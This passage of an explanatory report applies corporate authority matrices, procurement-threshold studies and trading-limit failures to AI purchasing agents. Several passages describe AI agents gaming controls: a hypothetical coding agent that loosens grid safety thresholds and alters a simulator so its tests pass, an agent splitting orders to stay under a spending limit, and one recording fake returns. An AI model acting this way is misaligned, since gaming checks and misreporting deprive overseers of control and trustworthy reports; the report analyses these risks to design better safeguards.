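*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an AI system whose goal, called a proxy, leaves out some of the attributes its principal cares about. In the paper's model, all attributes compete for limited resources, the proxy never changes, and the system optimises it completely.

The paper's example is a website that recommends content. The designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The total is highest, at 20, when each is 5. If the proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality, fully optimising it raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to about 14.1, while the total falls from 20 to about 14.1.

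More generally, one theorem shows that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower one of them further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. Another theorem shows that the principal's loss can be arbitrarily large, but only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and gains in other attributes eventually stop being worth the sacrifice.

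Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid this. The first is to require the system to keep every omitted attribute constant. Any improvement in the proxy is then a real improvement, provided the proxy correctly reflects the value of the included attributes. This is a strict form of separate limits, and it works only if the principal can identify what the system must leave alone. The second is to update the proxy regularly so that it focuses on whatever matters most at the time. This works if the system changes things slowly enough and reduces omitted attributes only when doing so improves the proxy.

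Later work shows that an imperfect proxy isn't always harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats a proxy as the true goal plus an error. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, choosing options with higher proxy scores keeps improving the goal. For example, if the goal and the error are independent and the goal's variance is four times the error's, about 80% of each further increase in the proxy is improvement in the goal.

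The result changes when extreme errors are much more common than a bell curve predicts, because the highest scores then come mainly from errors. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's cases, large errors also tend to occur where the goal is low, and choosing ever higher scores drives the goal towards its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes an intermediate case, in which further optimisation becomes useless but not harmful.

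How hard the system optimises also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a very capable system with a fixed goal causes a catastrophe unless its designers specify an impractically large amount of detail about what they want. In the paper's hypothetical example, a coding agent for a power grid has to reduce outages and pass simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The paper also shows that optimising some proxy goal only moderately can give better results than the status quo. The theorem doesn't give companies a safe level of optimisation.

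### When one limit can stand in for another

A limit on one dimension sometimes restricts another because the two are physically or practically linked. If the purchasing agent could contact customers only by post, at $1 a letter, a budget of $500 would limit it to 500 letters. Email removes this link, since emailing 40,000 customers costs almost nothing. A company that applies its old spending limits to an AI agent may therefore lose other limits that it never wrote down, such as a limit on how many customers can be contacted.

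A limit on one quantity can reduce the average of another that is strongly correlated with it, but it doesn't set a maximum for the other. Suppose more expensive orders have usually been harder to cancel, so a price cap has stopped most of the risky ones. Even with a correlation of 0.9, orders at the same price would still vary in how hard they are to cancel, with a standard deviation about 44% as large as that across all orders (√(1 − 0.9²), assuming a joint normal distribution). Some orders under the cap could therefore still be hard to cancel.

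That may be good enough if the agent chooses among a few ordinary suppliers. An agent that searches thousands of offers for the lowest price is more likely to find goods that are cheap because nobody can return them. Its orders would no longer follow the old pattern, and the company would need a separate limit on non-refundable purchases. Wang and Huang similarly conclude that effort on one aspect of quality can benefit a related aspect that isn't evaluated, but that the agent still neglects the unevaluated aspect unless the two are perfectly correlated.

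### Requiring more confidence for severe actions

A system often can't determine for certain whether an action is within its grant, for example when a request is ambiguous. Armesto and Kolb propose a risk-sensitive envelope, which permits an action a only if the probability that all the grant's conditions hold is at least α(R(a)). R is a score for the action's severity, and α is the required confidence, which never falls as severity rises. A company might require 80% confidence to hold a fare and 99% to buy the ticket.

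This is safer than a plain weighted score, because low severity only reduces the confidence required and doesn't permit a known breach. It also lets the agent handle minor tasks without asking about every small doubt. Armesto and Kolb present the idea as a framework for future testing and report no experiments. Small chances of error could still add up, since 1,000 severe actions, each with a true 99% probability of being authorised, would include about ten unauthorised ones.

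A single severity score also hides which dimension is at stake. An email to 40,000 customers and a five-year toner contract might get the same score, but the company would want its customer-service manager to check the email and its purchasing manager to check the contract. Armesto and Kolb do not specify how to calculate the score. An equal-weight average would again give the supplier deletion only 0.43. The highest of the three scores would give it 1.0, and keeping the scores separate would show that the problem is irreversibility.

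Even then, the required confidence is only about whether the action is authorised. If the grant has no condition on irreversible actions, the system could be certain that the grant permits the deletion, and the deletion would pass however severe it was.

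## How companies write authority matrices

Organisations needed to limit more than employees' spending long before they had AI agents, because employees also sign contracts, hire people and settle lawsuits. Many record these limits in a table called a delegation-of-authority matrix, or authority matrix. Each row is a type of decision, each column is a role or committee, and each entry gives that role or committee's part in the decision. Private companies rarely publish their matrices, but universities, hospitals and other public bodies often do.

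### Reading a matrix

*Centralized Authority & Decentralized Decision-Making* (2026) is the authority matrix of the American College of Cardiology, a professional society for heart specialists. Each entry gives a body one of four roles. A body that approves a proposal may also amend or reject it, while one that recommends can only put a proposal forward. Whoever decides must consult bodies with the third role beforehand and inform those with the fourth before making the decision public. An empty cell means the body has no formal role.

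| Decision | President | CEO | Board of Trustees | Other bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire or dismiss the CEO | Recommends | | Approves | |
| Hire or dismiss the CEO's direct reports | Is informed | Approves | | |
| Set the annual budget | | Is consulted | Approves | Finance committee recommends |
| Make investments | | | Is informed | Consultant recommends, investment subcommittee approves, finance committee is informed |
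| Use a chapter's logo on session materials | | | | The chapter approves |

None of these rows has a dollar limit. The CEO can choose senior staff without the board's approval, but can't approve even a small investment. The board can still overturn other bodies' decisions under the matrix.

Other organisations add columns. The *Schedule of Delegation* (2026) of SOAS, a university in London, has one column for conditions and limits and another for the rule each power comes from. An auditor can use the second to check whether the person who granted a power had it.

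Most matrices also divide decisions by value. The University of Waterloo's *Signing Authority and Approval Policy* (2025), from Canada, lists who may sign what. A general contract worth between $200,000 and $2 million needs one signature, from the finance vice-president or the chief financial officer. Above $2 million the president or provost must also sign, and above $10 million the board must approve as well.

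Some rows in the register apply the same rule whatever the amount. Borrowing needs two senior signatures even if the loan is tiny, while one payroll analyst can authorise a salary payment of any size, unless it is made by cheque. This is probably because the university approved the salaries when it hired the staff, whereas even a small loan can come with onerous conditions.

### Limits on things other than money

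The Post Office, a company owned by the British government, lets its chief executive approve operating spending of up to £15 million. But under its *Delegated Authorities Matrix* (2025), the board must approve, and the government must consent to, any loan or guarantee to an outsider, whatever the amount, and any deal that would stop the company using its trade mark. The board alone can approve a change of company name.

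One row comes close to a test of reversibility. The government must consent to an unusual transaction if the company would lose an asset it needs to carry on its planned business. If the company could keep exclusive use of the asset for the rest of its useful life, the board's approval is enough. The asset's price doesn't affect whose approval is needed.

The Post Office's *Delegated Authorities* (2024) set the chief executive's limit at £5 million. Within about 16 months, the company tripled that limit but left the rows on guarantees, the trade mark and the company name unchanged. It couldn't have raised the limit separately if each role had a single level of authority.

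Other published matrices limit several more things:

- **Contract length.** Under the University of Canterbury's *Research and Innovation Contracts Delegations Schedule* (2023), from New Zealand, the director of research and innovation may sign contracts worth up to $5 million and lasting up to seven years. A cheap ten-year contract therefore needs someone more senior.
- **Counterparty.** The provost of the University of Pittsburgh has a grant for international agreements that applies only when the university typically deals with the other signatories.
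- **Hiring.** Pittsburgh's vice chancellor for human resources may hire most staff but not buy goods or services. The chief financial officer's purchasing grant covers goods and services but not hiring.
- **Litigation.** At the Maricopa Community Colleges in Arizona, the general counsel may settle claims for up to $25,000. The chancellor may settle for up to $100,000 after consulting the general counsel, and only the board may go higher. Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *Reservation of Powers to the Board and Scheme of Delegation* (2025) instead leaves the approval of proposed action on litigation to the board.
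- **The organisation's name.** Under the University of Canterbury's *Governance Delegations Schedule*, only the vice-chancellor may let another organisation use the university's name. A less senior officer may approve branded merchandise.

Boards usually keep some decisions for themselves, which lawyers call reserved matters. Waterloo's board reserves the purchase and sale of land and buildings, and non-research contracts worth more than $10 million.

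These entries cover reversibility and affected parties only indirectly, by listing decisions that tend to be hard to undo or to affect many people, and the lists have gaps. At Waterloo, for example, a single research manager can sign a data-sharing agreement if no money changes hands, although nobody can reliably take back data once another institution has copied it. Research-ethics rules presumably protect the people whose data is shared, but the signing register has no column for affected people.

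### Closing the loopholes

A limit on each purchase gives people a reason to split a large purchase into smaller ones, and researchers have looked for this in spending records. Conestoga College's *Signing Authority Policy* bans employees from subdividing a project or awarding a series of consecutive purchases to one vendor to stay within their limits.

An aggregation rule is a more precise remedy, because it specifies what to add up before comparing the total with the limit. Waterloo counts all spending over the life of a contract, including any options to extend it. In 2024 the Post Office added up each project's spending across three budgets and sent the project to the board if the total exceeded £5 million.

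A limit on a contract's full value would catch the purchase of a $400 printer that commits the buyer to the seller's toner for five years. If the contract requires $40 of toner a month, its full value is $400 + 60 × $40 = $2,800, which is over the purchasing agent's limit of $500. If it sets no minimum purchase, the full value is unclear, and a limit on the contract's length works better. The University of Canterbury's *Contracts Delegations Schedule* uses both limits, with a maximum length of three years unless an entry allows longer.

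A dual signature requires two people to agree. Separation of duties goes further by giving different steps of a transaction to different people, so that nobody can complete a fraud or a serious mistake alone. Emily Carr University's *Expenditure and Contract Signing Authority* (2026) separates the power to sign a contract from the power to approve the spending. At Waterloo, the staff who release payments must wait until someone with authority over the expense has approved it, and releasing a payment above $500,000 takes two people.

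Conestoga also bars employees from approving anything that benefits them, including their own expenses. A manager could get around this rule by asking an assistant to pay for the manager's travel and then approving the assistant's card statement, so the college sends that statement to the manager's supervisor.

At Queen Victoria Hospital, the power to spend comes from approved plans and budgets, not from a spending limit. Its *Reservation of powers and scheme of delegation* (2023) emphasises that financial delegations "in themselves give no power to act". Managers can therefore move money around only within an agreed total and up to their individual limits. For spending, this combines the joint budget and the separate caps of the economic models.

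Most organisations also limit how far authority can be delegated. Waterloo bans sub-delegation for contracts worth $50,000 or more. At Pittsburgh, three senior officers may do whatever they consider necessary for the university's business, but they can't delegate that power. They can delegate narrower powers, such as purchasing, to people who report to them. Delegating further down generally needs the chancellor's approval.

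Expiry dates are less consistent. Fairleigh Dickinson University's *Delegation of Authority Letter* (2022) has blanks for an amount, the subjects of the contracts and a start date, but the authority continues until someone changes or revokes it. Waterloo requires temporary delegations to have an end date, generally within three months. Its managers must also report when someone with delegated authority leaves, because a former employee's authority is easy to forget.

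In an emergency, the chair and chief executive of NHS England, which runs the health service in England, can give urgent decisions to people who wouldn't normally make them. NHS England's *Scheme of Delegation* (2026) requires the two to report this to the next board meeting for approval after the event. The arrangement may last only as long as they consider reasonable, and the other rules still apply.

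### Why an internal limit may not bind a supplier

A matrix is an internal agreement that outsiders usually haven't read. The law in English-speaking countries therefore distinguishes actual authority, which the principal has given the agent, from apparent authority. An agent has apparent authority when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the principal has authorised an action. A job title or a history of honouring similar deals can be enough.

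Suppose a company forbids its purchasing manager to spend more than $500 but has paid the manager's $2,000 orders for a year without complaint. A supplier who accepts another $2,000 order can probably hold the company to it, unless the supplier knew about the limit. The company can still discipline the manager.

Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sells help with governing AI agents, claims that this doctrine "applies identically" to such agents. In its example, an agent called "VP of Procurement" has more apparent authority than one called "Junior Clerk", even if both have the same technical limits. The claim overstates settled law, because software isn't a legal person and can't be an agent in the ordinary legal sense. A court could still hold a company responsible by treating its software's messages as the company's own, so the advice about titles seems sound.

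A cap in the ordering tool stops orders above $500 from reaching the supplier, but it doesn't limit what the agent can promise by email. The purchasing agent could write to a supplier and promise to buy 10,000 filters next year, and the supplier might reasonably rely on that. The company would need to check outgoing emails for promises, or tell its suppliers that only orders from the ordering system count.

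### Powers that need naming one by one

A power of attorney is a document in which one person authorises another to act for them, often to manage their money if they become ill. Banks and other outsiders read it before acting on it. Many US states have adopted versions of a uniform act on powers of attorney. The version published by the Mississippi Secretary of State (2008) has one section on relying on a signed power of attorney and others on liability for refusing to accept one.

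Some powers require an express grant rather than a general one. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023), these include making a gift, changing a beneficiary designation, creating or revoking certain trusts, and delegating the authority to someone else. The Utah Legislature's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024) has much the same list. Even an express grant doesn't permit an action that another agreement covering the property prohibits.

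For all these powers, price is a poor guide to the harm they can do. Changing a beneficiary costs nothing at the time, but the person who loses the inheritance may not find out until the principal has died and can no longer correct it. In Texas, an agent who isn't a close relative can't use such powers to acquire the principal's property unless the document provides otherwise, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Est. Code Section 751.031*. General permission to make gifts therefore doesn't let a hired adviser give the principal's property to themselves.

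For an agent with broad access, a list of powers that require an express grant is a better model than a spending table. A company could let its purchasing agent "manage supplies" and still require an express grant before the agent deletes records, writes to all customers, signs a contract longer than a year or starts another agent. If the company forgot to mention deletions in the grant, the agent would have no authority to make them. However, someone has to draw up the list, and companies have had far less time to learn about AI agents than state legislatures have had to learn which powers over property people abuse.

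### Which devices work without an employee

Authority matrices rely on employees' knowledge and judgement to apply rules that can't be written as a table of thresholds. Waterloo allows delegation only to people with the knowledge, experience and judgement to use the authority well, and expects negotiators to flag agreements that may be controversial. NHS England forbids using delegated powers in a way likely to cause "public concern", and can discipline staff who break its rules. The Post Office expects staff to escalate some proposals that are "novel or contentious".

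A language model can often recognise a controversial proposal, so clauses that depend on recognising one have some use for AI agents. But the company doesn't know how reliably its agent will recognise them. The company can reasonably let the agent use its judgement to stop an action that the written limits allow, but letting it override those limits would be much riskier.

The time people take to place orders is also an unwritten control on their spending. Waterloo lets the operators in its copy centre buy goods for up to $10,000 per transaction, and the register doesn't limit the number of transactions. An operator who tried to place 200 such orders in a day would reach the limit of the department's budget, and a colleague would probably raise concerns, long before the total reached $2 million. Software can place the orders in minutes, so its matrix needs a rate limit as well as a cumulative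 limit.

Several devices work better in software than on paper. A login can expire at midnight even if nobody remembers to revoke it, and software can block an agent from passing on authority it doesn't have. Reserved matters are safest when the agent has no tool to carry them out. Aggregation is easier if one program counts the orders of every agent in the company. If each agent's orders were counted separately, five agents could split a purchase that none of them could make alone.

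Dual signature is harder to transfer to AI agents because two copies of the same model that read the same misleading invoice are likely to make the same mistake. If two reviewers each miss one bad order in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. Two copies of the same model might both miss nearly one in ten. The second signature should come from a person, or at least from a check that works differently and uses a different source of information.

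Separation of duties fails because companies give one agent access to everything. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026), a trade-press article, warns about an agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments. An attacker who controlled that agent could invent a supplier and pay it. Splitting the work among three agents helps only if they have separate logins and none can tell the next to skip its checks.

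Emergency powers are the part of a company's authority matrix that transfers least well to AI agents. They rely on the board ratifying a decision afterward, which works when the board can still reverse the decision or at least punish whoever made it. If an agent emails 40,000 customers because it wrongly believes a product is dangerous, the board can do neither at its next meeting. An agent's emergency authority should probably cover only actions that limit harm and are easy to undo, such as pausing an order.

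Employees who break the rules may lose their jobs, and some may be personally liable, but a company can't recover damages from its own software, so liability falls on people. A named manager can bear some of the responsibility, but this does little good if the manager oversees thousands of actions a day and has no practical way to check them.

### Matrices for AI agents

*Agent Action Authorization Matrix* is a published template that adapts the authority matrix to AI agents. Its columns list the action, the target system, the required conditions and the record the agent must leave, instead of roles. For example, an agent may create a draft case in a case-management tool if it assigns the case to a human reviewer. The template recommends drafts over final actions for regulated decisions, which keeps many of them reversible.

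A separate table lists prohibited actions, such as executing a financial transaction or deleting logs, with a technical means of blocking each one. Another limits the agent's actions per minute, dollars per day, notifications per hour, working hours and business unit. Most of the matrices for employees don't limit actions per minute, because employees don't work fast enough to need it.

The template has some weaknesses. It describes the dollar limit as impossible to override, yet enforces it with an approval gate, which presumably lets a person authorise more. It limits notifications to avoid "alert fatigue", which protects the people who monitor the agent more than any customers it contacts. One trigger for human review is low confidence, which won't catch errors the agent makes with high confidence. The template is a blank form, so it provides no evidence that agents with such a matrix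 cause less harm.

Thoughtworks markets its own Agentic Scope of Authority Framework. People write the agent's purpose and name an executive accountable for it. The platform then enforces spending caps, blocks contracts with forbidden terms such as unlimited liability, and passes any negotiation above a set amount to a person. Thoughtworks claims the framework keeps agents "safely, legally and strictly" within their mandates, but reports no trial or comparison to support this.

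Its motivating example comes from April 2026, when a company called Andon Labs gave an agent a three-year shop lease in San Francisco, $100,000 and an instruction to make a profit. By Thoughtworks's account, the agent bought stock and hired staff, which a person later ratified. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan because of a mistake with a form, and scheduled nobody to work on opening day. The $100,000 limited what the agent could spend, but under a grant like Pittsburgh's, it would have needed separate authority to hire anyone.

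The template also requires tests before the agent goes into service. Testers must make the agent attempt prohibited actions and exceed its rate limits, and confirm that the system blocks or slows each attempt and records it.

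## Studies of officials and managers working under spending limits

Most research on how people behave under spending limits covers government buyers, because governments publish records of what they buy and companies usually don't.

### More authority for buyers in Punjab

*The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan. It covered about 600 officials in 26 districts who bought ordinary supplies, such as paper and toner, for public offices. Normally, a government accountant had to approve each purchase before the supplier got paid, and could keep asking for more documents.

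The researchers assigned the officials to four groups at random. One group got more authority, with cash they could spend without advance approval and a shorter list of documents that the accountants could demand. Another group could win bonuses of up to two months' salary for getting good value. A third group got both, and the fourth carried on as before. A low price can reflect low quality, such as thinner paper, so the researchers also recorded the features of each item and compared prices for similar goods.

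More authority alone cut prices by about 9% without lowering quality, while bonuses alone had little effect on average. Extra authority saved more money in districts where the accountant tended to hold back approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses worked only where the accountant didn't cause such delays.

A likely reason is that suppliers charge more when they expect to wait months for their money. An official who still needs approval can do little about that, however large the bonus. When the accountant is prompt, the official already has much control over the price, so a bonus can make a difference and extra authority adds little. The 9% is therefore an average over slow and prompt accountants, and an office that approves purchases within a day should expect a smaller effect.

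VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a plain-language summary of the experiment, argues that checks before a purchase probably do more harm than good in many places. It suggests more autonomy, combined with rigorous audits afterwards. Auditing afterwards suits purchases of paper and toner much better than it suits irreversible actions, because one overpriced box does little damage and an auditor who notices it can prevent the next one.

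### How to measure bunching

Most of the other evidence comes from thresholds in procurement law. Below a certain value, a buyer may use a quick procedure or choose which firms to invite. Above it, the buyer must follow stricter rules, often including an open competition. A buyer who wants to avoid those rules has a reason to keep a purchase just below the threshold, and economists call the resulting cluster of purchases there "bunching".

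A city might require an open competition for purchases above $10,000. If the number of purchases falls by 10 with each extra $1,000 in price at values far from the threshold, a researcher can extend this trend across the threshold and compare it with the actual number of purchases there.

| Value of purchase | Expected | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 to $9,000 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
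| $9,000 to $10,000 | 100 | 140 | +40 |
| $10,000 to $11,000 | 90 | 30 | −60 |
| $11,000 to $12,000 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

There are 40 more purchases than expected (40% more) just below the threshold and 60 fewer just above it. If the extra 40 came from above the threshold, the other 20 missing purchases probably never happened, because they weren't worth the trouble of a competition.

The numbers don't show how the 40 purchases got below the threshold. A buyer might have ordered less, underestimated the cost on purpose or split a large purchase into two. But splitting turns one purchase into several, so if it were common, raising the threshold should reduce the total number of purchases.

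People also like round budgets, so there might be a spike at $10,000 even without a rule. The best studies therefore use thresholds that were new or had moved, and check whether the spike appears or moves with the threshold.

### Thresholds in four countries

At the start of the 2011 fiscal year, the US government raised the limit on contracts for which federal officials could use simplified procedures from $100,000 to $150,000. Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, found a spike in contracts just below $100,000 before the change and just below $150,000 after it, with both spikes visible in the year of the change. Carril estimates that the higher limit led to about 4,100 more contracts and over $500 million in extra spending a year.

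Splitting doesn't seem to explain the American spike. The spike looked almost the same among offices that had bought from a given firm only once that year, and among offices that had bought a given product only once. After the change, the number of contracts around the threshold also rose more at offices with heavy bunching, whereas splitting would have made it fall.

In Italy, public bodies could more easily choose which firms to invite to bid for building works below €300,000, and the procedure became simpler still below €200,000. In *Procurement with Manipulation*, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues (2022) estimate that between 2000 and 2005 there were about 250 more contracts than expected just below the higher threshold and 400 more just below the lower one. An engineer employed by the public body estimates each project's value, which gives that body some room to adjust it.

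In July 2006, the Czech Republic began letting officials invite at least five firms of their choice to bid on a contract, instead of opening it to any firm, if its expected value was below a threshold. For construction, the threshold was 20 million koruna, or about $1 million. Palguta and Pertold (2017) compared contract values before and after the reform and found bunching just below the thresholds in construction and services, and less in goods.

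The largest numbers come from Colombia, where the thresholds depend on each public body's budget and rise every January with the minimum wage. In 2024, the bodies with the smallest budgets could avoid an open tender for contracts of up to 364 million pesos, or just under $90,000, and use an even quicker procedure for contracts of up to a tenth of that. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, found 49,631 more purchases than expected just below the lower threshold, equal to 86% of all purchases priced within 5% below it. Consulting contracts, which follow the same procedure whatever their value, showed no bunching.

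### What changed besides the amount

The table shows what happened to the contracts. The American row compares contracts of $100,000 to $150,000 before and after they became eligible for the simplified procedure. The other rows describe contracts that officials appear to have moved below a threshold. An empty cell means the study's main results don't cover that outcome.

| Study | Competition | Price | Delays and changes | Supplier |
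|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carril, United States | | | Delays 5.7 days shorter, cost overruns $2,800 lower | |
| Coviello and colleagues, Italy | Fewer bidders | Better or worse, depending on the threshold | Shorter delays, lower cost overruns | More repeat winners, with less financial risk |
| Palguta and Pertold, Czech Republic | | Higher when the winner had hidden owners | | Three times as likely to have hidden owners |
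| Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, Colombia | 3.5 bidders instead of 7.0 | Discount of 4.6% instead of 8.7% | More additions after the award | More repeat winners, at the lower threshold |

The Colombian price and competition figures are for the higher threshold, where bunching was much less common. At the lower threshold, the number of bidders hardly changed. A separate study of the Czech Republic by Palguta found that winners of manipulated tenders faced fewer rivals.

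In three of the four countries, a spending limit affected who got the work. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts a shift towards whatever an employer rewards, but here a limit caused a shift without any bonus. The thresholds also didn't reliably hold spending down. Colombian buyers may increase a contract by up to half after awarding it, and 46% of the contracts bunched below the higher threshold ended up above it. A rule that counted later additions towards the threshold would have made this harder.

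Buyers also changed the timing of their purchases. Colombian law bans most public bodies from awarding contracts without competition in the four months before a presidential election. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that such awards rose by 209% in the two weeks before the ban and fell by 95% during it. They detected no net change over the whole cycle. Small purchases, which remained legal, rose by 18% during the ban.

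These studies provide much less evidence on the other dimensions of a grant. None measured whether a purchase could be undone, and the people affected by purchases appear in them mainly as bidders. A road built late or badly also affects its users, but the studies capture this only through measures such as delays.

### Whether discretion was worth it

The American and Italian results favour discretion. Cost overruns on the newly eligible American contracts fell by 32% and delays by 7%, though Carril's combined index of contract performance improved by only 0.03 standard deviations. The index measures how smoothly a contract ran, which is not quite the same as the quality of what the government bought. Carril checked whether the two were related on 390 government IT projects and found that those with better-run contracts also got better ratings from the agencies' technology chiefs.

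Italy later moved its thresholds in a 2006 reform, which gave Coviello and colleagues a second test. After the reform, officials manipulated values less and used less discretion, and the works had worse outcomes. An earlier paper, *The effect of discretion on procurement performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2016), compared works just above and just below a threshold. It used a part of the Italian data without signs of bunching, because the comparison is fair only if officials couldn't choose which side a project fell on. Discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly, but didn't worsen the outcomes the paper measured.

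Czech evidence, by contrast, suggests corruption. *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (Palguta and Pertold, 2015) gives three reasons why an official might understate a contract's value: to save the organisation time and money, to avoid effort, or to steer the contract to an ally. The first two don't explain why firms with hidden owners won so many of these contracts. Czech companies could at the time issue bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds them and leave no record of the owner, so an official could secretly own part of the winning firm. This evidence is indirect, since hidden ownership makes corruption easier but doesn't prove it.

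The studies disagree partly because they had data on different outcomes. The gains in Italy and the United States are mostly reductions in delays and overruns, which the Czech data don't include, and Italian buyers also attracted fewer bidders when they manipulated values. But differences in the data can't explain all of the disagreement, because manipulation was associated with lower cost overruns in Italy and more additions to contracts in Colombia.

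Carril's explanation is that discretion is beneficial when most officials want what the government wants. In Carril's model, such officials handle about 82% of transactions, and the stricter rules cost buyers and sellers an average of $12,800 a contract. The best threshold in the model is $345,000, more than twice the actual one at the time. Carril infers the 82% largely from contracts going worse under the stricter rules, so it isn't independent evidence of honesty.

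The type of official mattered in other countries too, but not consistently. In Italy, ministries and other bodies with appointed heads bunched heavily, while elected local governments didn't. In Colombia, local governments under elected mayors and governors bunched more at the lower threshold than national agencies did. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño suggest this is because Colombian mayors and governors can't run for immediate re-election, so voters have less hold over them.

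Using confidential records of Italian corruption investigations, Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues found in *Rules, Discretion and Corruption in Procurement* that discretionary procedures were associated with corruption only when competition was also limited. This doesn't prove that more bidders would have prevented the corruption, but it suggests a sensible compromise. An organisation could raise a spending limit and separately require a minimum number of competing offers, so that greater freedom to spend doesn't make it easier to favour a particular supplier.

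### What this says about AI agents

None of these numbers transfers to AI agents. An agent has no personal wealth or election at stake, so it has no reason of its own to favour a firm with hidden owners. An audit after the purchase can deter an official who fears for their career, but it restrains an agent only if somebody uses the findings to change the agent or its grant of authority. The saving in Punjab depended on officials using their new authority to look for better prices, and a company would have to check that its agent does the same.

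An agent could still learn to stay just below a limit if its developer optimised it for the wrong target. Suppose orders above $500 need approval, and the developer scores a purchasing agent on how many orders it completes without asking for help. The agent then scores higher if it chooses a $490 part over a more suitable one at $520, or splits a large order into two that each fall below the limit.

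Sellers and employees can have their own reasons to keep an agent's purchases under its spending limit. A seller who learns that the agent can spend up to $500 without approval can charge $499 for something worth $400, and an employee who dislikes waiting for approval can split a large request into two small ones. The company's records could therefore show purchases bunched below the limit even if the limit doesn't affect the agent's own choices.

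A company can investigate this much more easily than a government can, because it doesn't have to wait for the law to change. It can give copies of the same agent the same requests with a limit of $500, a limit of $700 and no limit, and see whether the spike moves. It should also vary the wording of the limit, which could affect a language model's behaviour even when the rule stays the same. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tests AI purchasing agents in a similar way, giving them five standing instructions, from "buy only if certain, else ask" to "just buy the best match", while keeping everything else fixed. It also tries 24 rewordings that keep the meaning of an instruction, and eight trivial edits that shouldn't affect what the agent buys.

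In the procurement studies, much of the change was in how many firms competed, who won and what happened to the contract later. The company's test of spending limits should therefore record and compare these as well as the amounts. It should also record the cancellation terms of each order, which the procurement studies didn't measure.

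## Trading losses under limits that measured the wrong quantity

Banks and brokers set limits for their traders much as other companies do for their buyers, but the sums are larger and the records more detailed. After a very large loss, investigators can often reconstruct which limits applied, what they measured and who noticed the breaches. They did so for three losses between 2008 and 2012, at Société Générale, JPMorgan and Knight Capital.

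### Société Générale: a limit on net positions

A trader's gross exposure is the total value of their bets on rising and falling prices. Net exposure is the bets on a rise minus the bets on a fall. A trader who has bought €100 million of contracts on a share index and sold €98 million of nearly identical ones has a gross exposure of €198 million and a net exposure of €2 million. If the index falls by 10%, the trader loses €10 million on the first set and gains €9.8 million on the second. Net exposure is therefore a good measure of market risk, as long as both sets of contracts are real.

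Jérôme Kerviel's job at Société Générale, a large French bank, was to run pairs of portfolios that offset each other in this way. The French Ministry of the Economy's *Rapport au Premier ministre* (2008) explains that the risk in such work should be small compared with the gross commitments. His desk therefore had a limit of €125 million on its net position, according to *Mission Green* (2008), the report by the bank's internal inspectors.

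Kerviel placed real bets in one direction and entered fake trades in the other, so the bank's systems showed little net exposure. For the fake trades, he favoured types that the bank didn't immediately confirm with the other party, and he cancelled each one before anybody checked it. The inspectors counted 947 fake trades. By 18 January 2008 he had bet €49 billion on a rise in European share indices, nearly 400 times the desk's limit. The bank discovered the position two days later and sold it over three days in a falling market, losing €6.4 billion. Hidden profits of €1.5 billion from 2007 reduced the overall loss to €4.9 billion.

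The limit covered only the net amount of money. France's banking regulator fined the bank €4 million and criticised the lack of any limit on gross positions or on positions held within a single day (*Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire*, 2008). A fake sale of €49 billion reduces a net exposure of €49 billion to zero but raises the gross exposure to €98 billion. To get under a gross limit, Kerviel would have had to hide the real trades, which the exchange and his brokers also had on record. The bank later introduced limits on the nominal value of positions, meaning the full face value of the contracts, according to the Risk.net article *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*.

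A gross limit would have had to be fairly high, because the desk's legitimate work also involved large offsetting positions, but it could still have been far below €49 billion.

The bank also calculated its exposure from records that Kerviel could change. The Commission bancaire found that traders on the desk had very broad rights to create, alter and delete trades. An AI agent could have similar access without anyone intending fraud. Suppose a company limits its purchasing agent to $500 a month, net of refunds, and lets the agent record returns. The agent could order $50,000 of parts, record $49,600 of expected returns and remain within its limit, even if the supplier never accepts the goods back. The company should calculate net spending from payments and supplier invoices that the agent can't edit, and should also limit total orders before refunds.

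Kerviel's managers had several warnings. In October 2007 the risk department told them that the desk was €10 million over its limit because of positions in three companies' shares. The managers didn't investigate the cause, and a week later Kerviel's hidden bet against share indices reached €30 billion. In November the exchange Eurex asked about his strategy, citing a purchase of 6,000 contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours. The bank passed on his explanations without properly checking them. The desk had exceeded its limits so often that, in the Commission bancaire's view, the limits worked more as alerts than as binding constraints.

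### JPMorgan: a limit on estimated losses

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. The bank limited the office's risk partly by capping its value at risk, or VaR, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a fairly bad day. A one-day VaR of $100 million at 95% confidence means that the portfolio should lose more than $100 million on only one day in twenty. VaR doesn't measure how far losses could exceed that amount, so two portfolios with the same VaR can have very different losses on their worst days.

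VaR also depends on the model behind it. If daily results follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of $60 million, the 95% VaR is 1.645 × $60 million, or about $99 million. A model that wrongly puts the standard deviation at $30 million gives a VaR of about $49 million. The office could then double its positions and still report a VaR of about $99 million.

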